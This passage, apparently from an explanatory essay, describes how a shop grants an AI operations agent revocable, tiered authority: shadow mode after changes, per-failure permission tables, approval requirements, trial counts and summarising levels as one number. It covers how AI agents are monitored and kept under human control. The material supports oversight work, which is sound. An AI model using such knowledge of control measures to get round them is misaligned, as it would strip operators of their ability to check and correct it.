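A level can become out of date even if the agent doesn't change. For example, a new release of Catalogue might start keeping shopping data in memory, which would make restarts harmful.

The shop follows the advice of Zhao and colleagues to make authority revocable. It returns the agent to shadow mode whenever the agent gets a new model, new instructions or a new tool, or when the monitoring changes or the database is redesigned. The shop then repeats the tests, adding every real incident since the last review. It also watches for gradual changes, such as engineers rejecting more of the agent's proposals.

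Zheng and colleagues note that lowering permission doesn't require a new assessment of ability. The shop can therefore act on a suspicion. If a restart goes wrong, the shop can require approval the same night and investigate the next day.

### One number or a table?

The result for Catalogue might look like this, using the authority levels of Zhao and colleagues. At Level 2 the agent only investigates, at Level 3 it needs approval for each change, and at Level 4 it can act alone within set limits.

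| Failure type | Permitted action | Off-peak | Evening peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Restart one pod at a time | Authority Level 4 | Authority Level 3 |
| Rising traffic | Add replicas, up to a maximum | Authority Level 4 | Authority Level 4 |
| Bad release, database unchanged | Roll back | Authority Level 3 | Authority Level 3 |
| Bad release, database changed | None | Authority Level 2 | Authority Level 2 |
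| One slow cell | Drain the cell | Authority Level 3 | Authority Level 2 |
| Anything else | None | Authority Level 2 | Authority Level 2 |

The table has to list actions as well as failures because a repair that fixes one fault may be useless for another. Qi and colleagues give the example of a routing fault that requires rolling back a traffic rule. Restarting the service that shows the errors would not help, even if the agent can do so reliably.

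An overall success rate would also depend on the mix of failures. An agent that fixes every memory leak and no database fault scores 90% in a month when nine out of ten incidents are leaks and 50% in a month when half are, even though the agent hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through "many narrow envelopes" of permitted action, which the table describes.

More detail requires more testing, though. Each of the three entries at authority Level 4 needs its own 59 trials, or 177 in total. A team with 30 types of failure could not test them all this thoroughly, so it would have to leave most of them at Levels 2 and 3.

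There is also a reasonable case for a single number. A purchasing department comparing ten agents can't study ten tables with different rows, and a customer or journalist will probably remember only one figure. Zheng and colleagues kept their scale to five levels partly because engineers, lawyers and risk managers all have to use it. They warn that people may ignore an overly complicated framework or apply it inconsistently.

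A buyer can get a useful number by writing the table first and asking each seller for the lowest level its agent reaches in any row. For Catalogue, that number is authority Level 2. This understates what the agent can do with memory leaks, which it can handle alone, but the shop can correctly conclude that it still needs an engineer on call.
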